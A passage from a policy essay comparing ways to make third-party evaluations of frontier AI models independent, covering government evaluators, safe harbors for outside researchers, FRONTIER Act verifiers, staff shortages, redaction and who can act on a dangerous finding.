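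According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final order. A voluntary system needs willing companies, so their support does not make the order a bad policy. But an evaluator that depends on their participation has a reason not to alienate them.

A government that hires a private evaluator can also take on that evaluator's conflicts of interest. The US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, made Scale AI its first approved outside evaluator, although Scale sold training data to some of the developers whose models it could test. Under the terms in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, developers could have Scale test their models using methods it had designed with the institute, then decide whether to share the results with the government. Scale correctly argued that governments would otherwise have to build expensive testing facilities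 of their own, but letting developers withhold bad results leaves them under little public oversight.

A law could give public evaluators the right to test models before release and publish the results. They would then depend less on developers' goodwill, although the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has struggled to get documents despite a strong legal right to them. Public evaluators would still depend on politicians. A separate agency with its own budget might resist political pressure better than an office inside a department that promotes business.

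### Researchers whom nobody hired

Researchers can also test a public model without an invitation. This can break the developer's terms of use, because a researcher checking whether a model will help build a weapon has to ask the same questions as someone who wants to build one. The developer might close the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports on a workshop that discussed the need for "safe harbors", which would protect outside evaluators from legal action over their tests if they acted in good faith and followed set procedures. Ideally, evaluators would also keep their accounts, since losing them would end the research.

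Criminals could pretend to be researchers, so the protection would need conditions. A researcher might have to register beforehand, avoid other people's data and report a dangerous flaw privately before publishing it. The developer should not decide who can register, because it could exclude its critics.

This arrangement does well on payment and publication, since the developer does not select the researchers, pay them or edit their work. But they can usually test only products already on sale and cannot read internal records. Their work is still a useful check on hired evaluators, who will be more careful if an outsider might find what they missed.

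### How the proposals compare

The table applies the four tests of independence to each proposal. The entries for licensed verifiers follow the FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal | Who selects and pays | Who receives the report | What the evaluator may see | What it may publish or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | Better: the fund does both | Better if the fund receives it | No change | No change |
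| Licensed verifiers | No change: the developer does both | Better: the government and the developer at the same time | Better: unredacted records, systems and staff | Better: a redacted report, and a warning that could lead to a government order |
| Compulsory insurance | Better: the insurer chooses the inspector, though the developer chooses the insurer | Better: the insurer | Better if the insurer insists | Nothing to publish; refusing cover could delay a release |
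| Accreditation, rotation and bans on other services | Slightly better: fewer ties to the developer | No change | No change | No change |
| Government evaluators | Better: the government does both | Better: public officials | No change if testing is voluntary | Depends on the law |
| Protection for uninvited researchers | Better: the developer does neither | Better: anyone | No change: usually only public models | Better for publication; no power to stop |

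Some of the proposals could be combined. For example, Congress could keep the access and reporting rules in the FRONTIER Act but have the government assign each verifier and collect its fee from the developer. The developer could then no longer dismiss a strict verifier. This would also remove the competition that Hadfield's supporters value, though verifiers could still compete for their licences by proposing better methods.

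### Too few experts and too many secrets

All the proposals need people who can test advanced models, but such people are scarce and most of them learned their skills at AI companies. According to a statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They admired UK AISI, which had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying well above normal government salaries, recruiting quickly and sending recruiters to California.

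Strict independence rules make the shortage worse. Suppose six evaluators are qualified for a particular test. Two sell software to the developer, one has reached its rotation limit and another is too busy. A fund could then choose between only two, and the developer would have a good idea of which to expect. If a rule disqualified those two as well, the EU's code might let the developer release its model with no outside evaluation.

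It might therefore be better to tolerate small, disclosed conflicts of interest until there are more evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would have congressional auditors report every year on how many verifiers are licensed, whether they can meet demand and what threatens their independence. Congress could then tighten the rules as the market grows.

Even when an evaluator has no conflicts of interest, secrecy is a problem because the public cannot see all the evidence behind its report. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by letting the government see the full report and the public see a redacted one. However, developers could redact details of their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which the report is supposed to assess. If a report found a serious weakness in a safeguard, the public version might omit most of that finding.

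Koivula and Tlaie suggest encrypted analysis and secure testing environments, which could let evaluators run tests without copying a developer's secrets. These would help with model weights and other data, but they are less useful for interviewing engineers privately or deciding how much of an unflattering conclusion to publish.

### Who acts on a bad result?

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay from an online forum, argues that evaluations are useful only if regulations require action when a result is worrying. This goes too far, as developers have fixed flaws that outsiders reported. But it is a fair criticism of most of the arrangements in the table, since the developer can still release a model after a fully independent evaluator finds a serious danger in it.

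The FRONTIER Act would require a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. This arrangement resembles the stop-work authority at Hanford, except that the verifier would only report the risk.

The secretary would also belong to an administration that wants the industry to grow. Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown because he wants the United States to stay ahead of China. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists promoting innovation and reducing regulation among the goals of the order on government testing. Hanford's safety regulator had a similar problem because it answered to managers who wanted the project to succeed.

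The bill's definition of acceptable risk would make this pressure harder to detect. Under the bill, safety measures are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an official who expected enormous benefits could approve a very dangerous model without ignoring the verifier's findings. A fixed limit on the chance of a catastrophe would make such an approval harder to justify, but evaluators would need a reliable way to estimate that chance.
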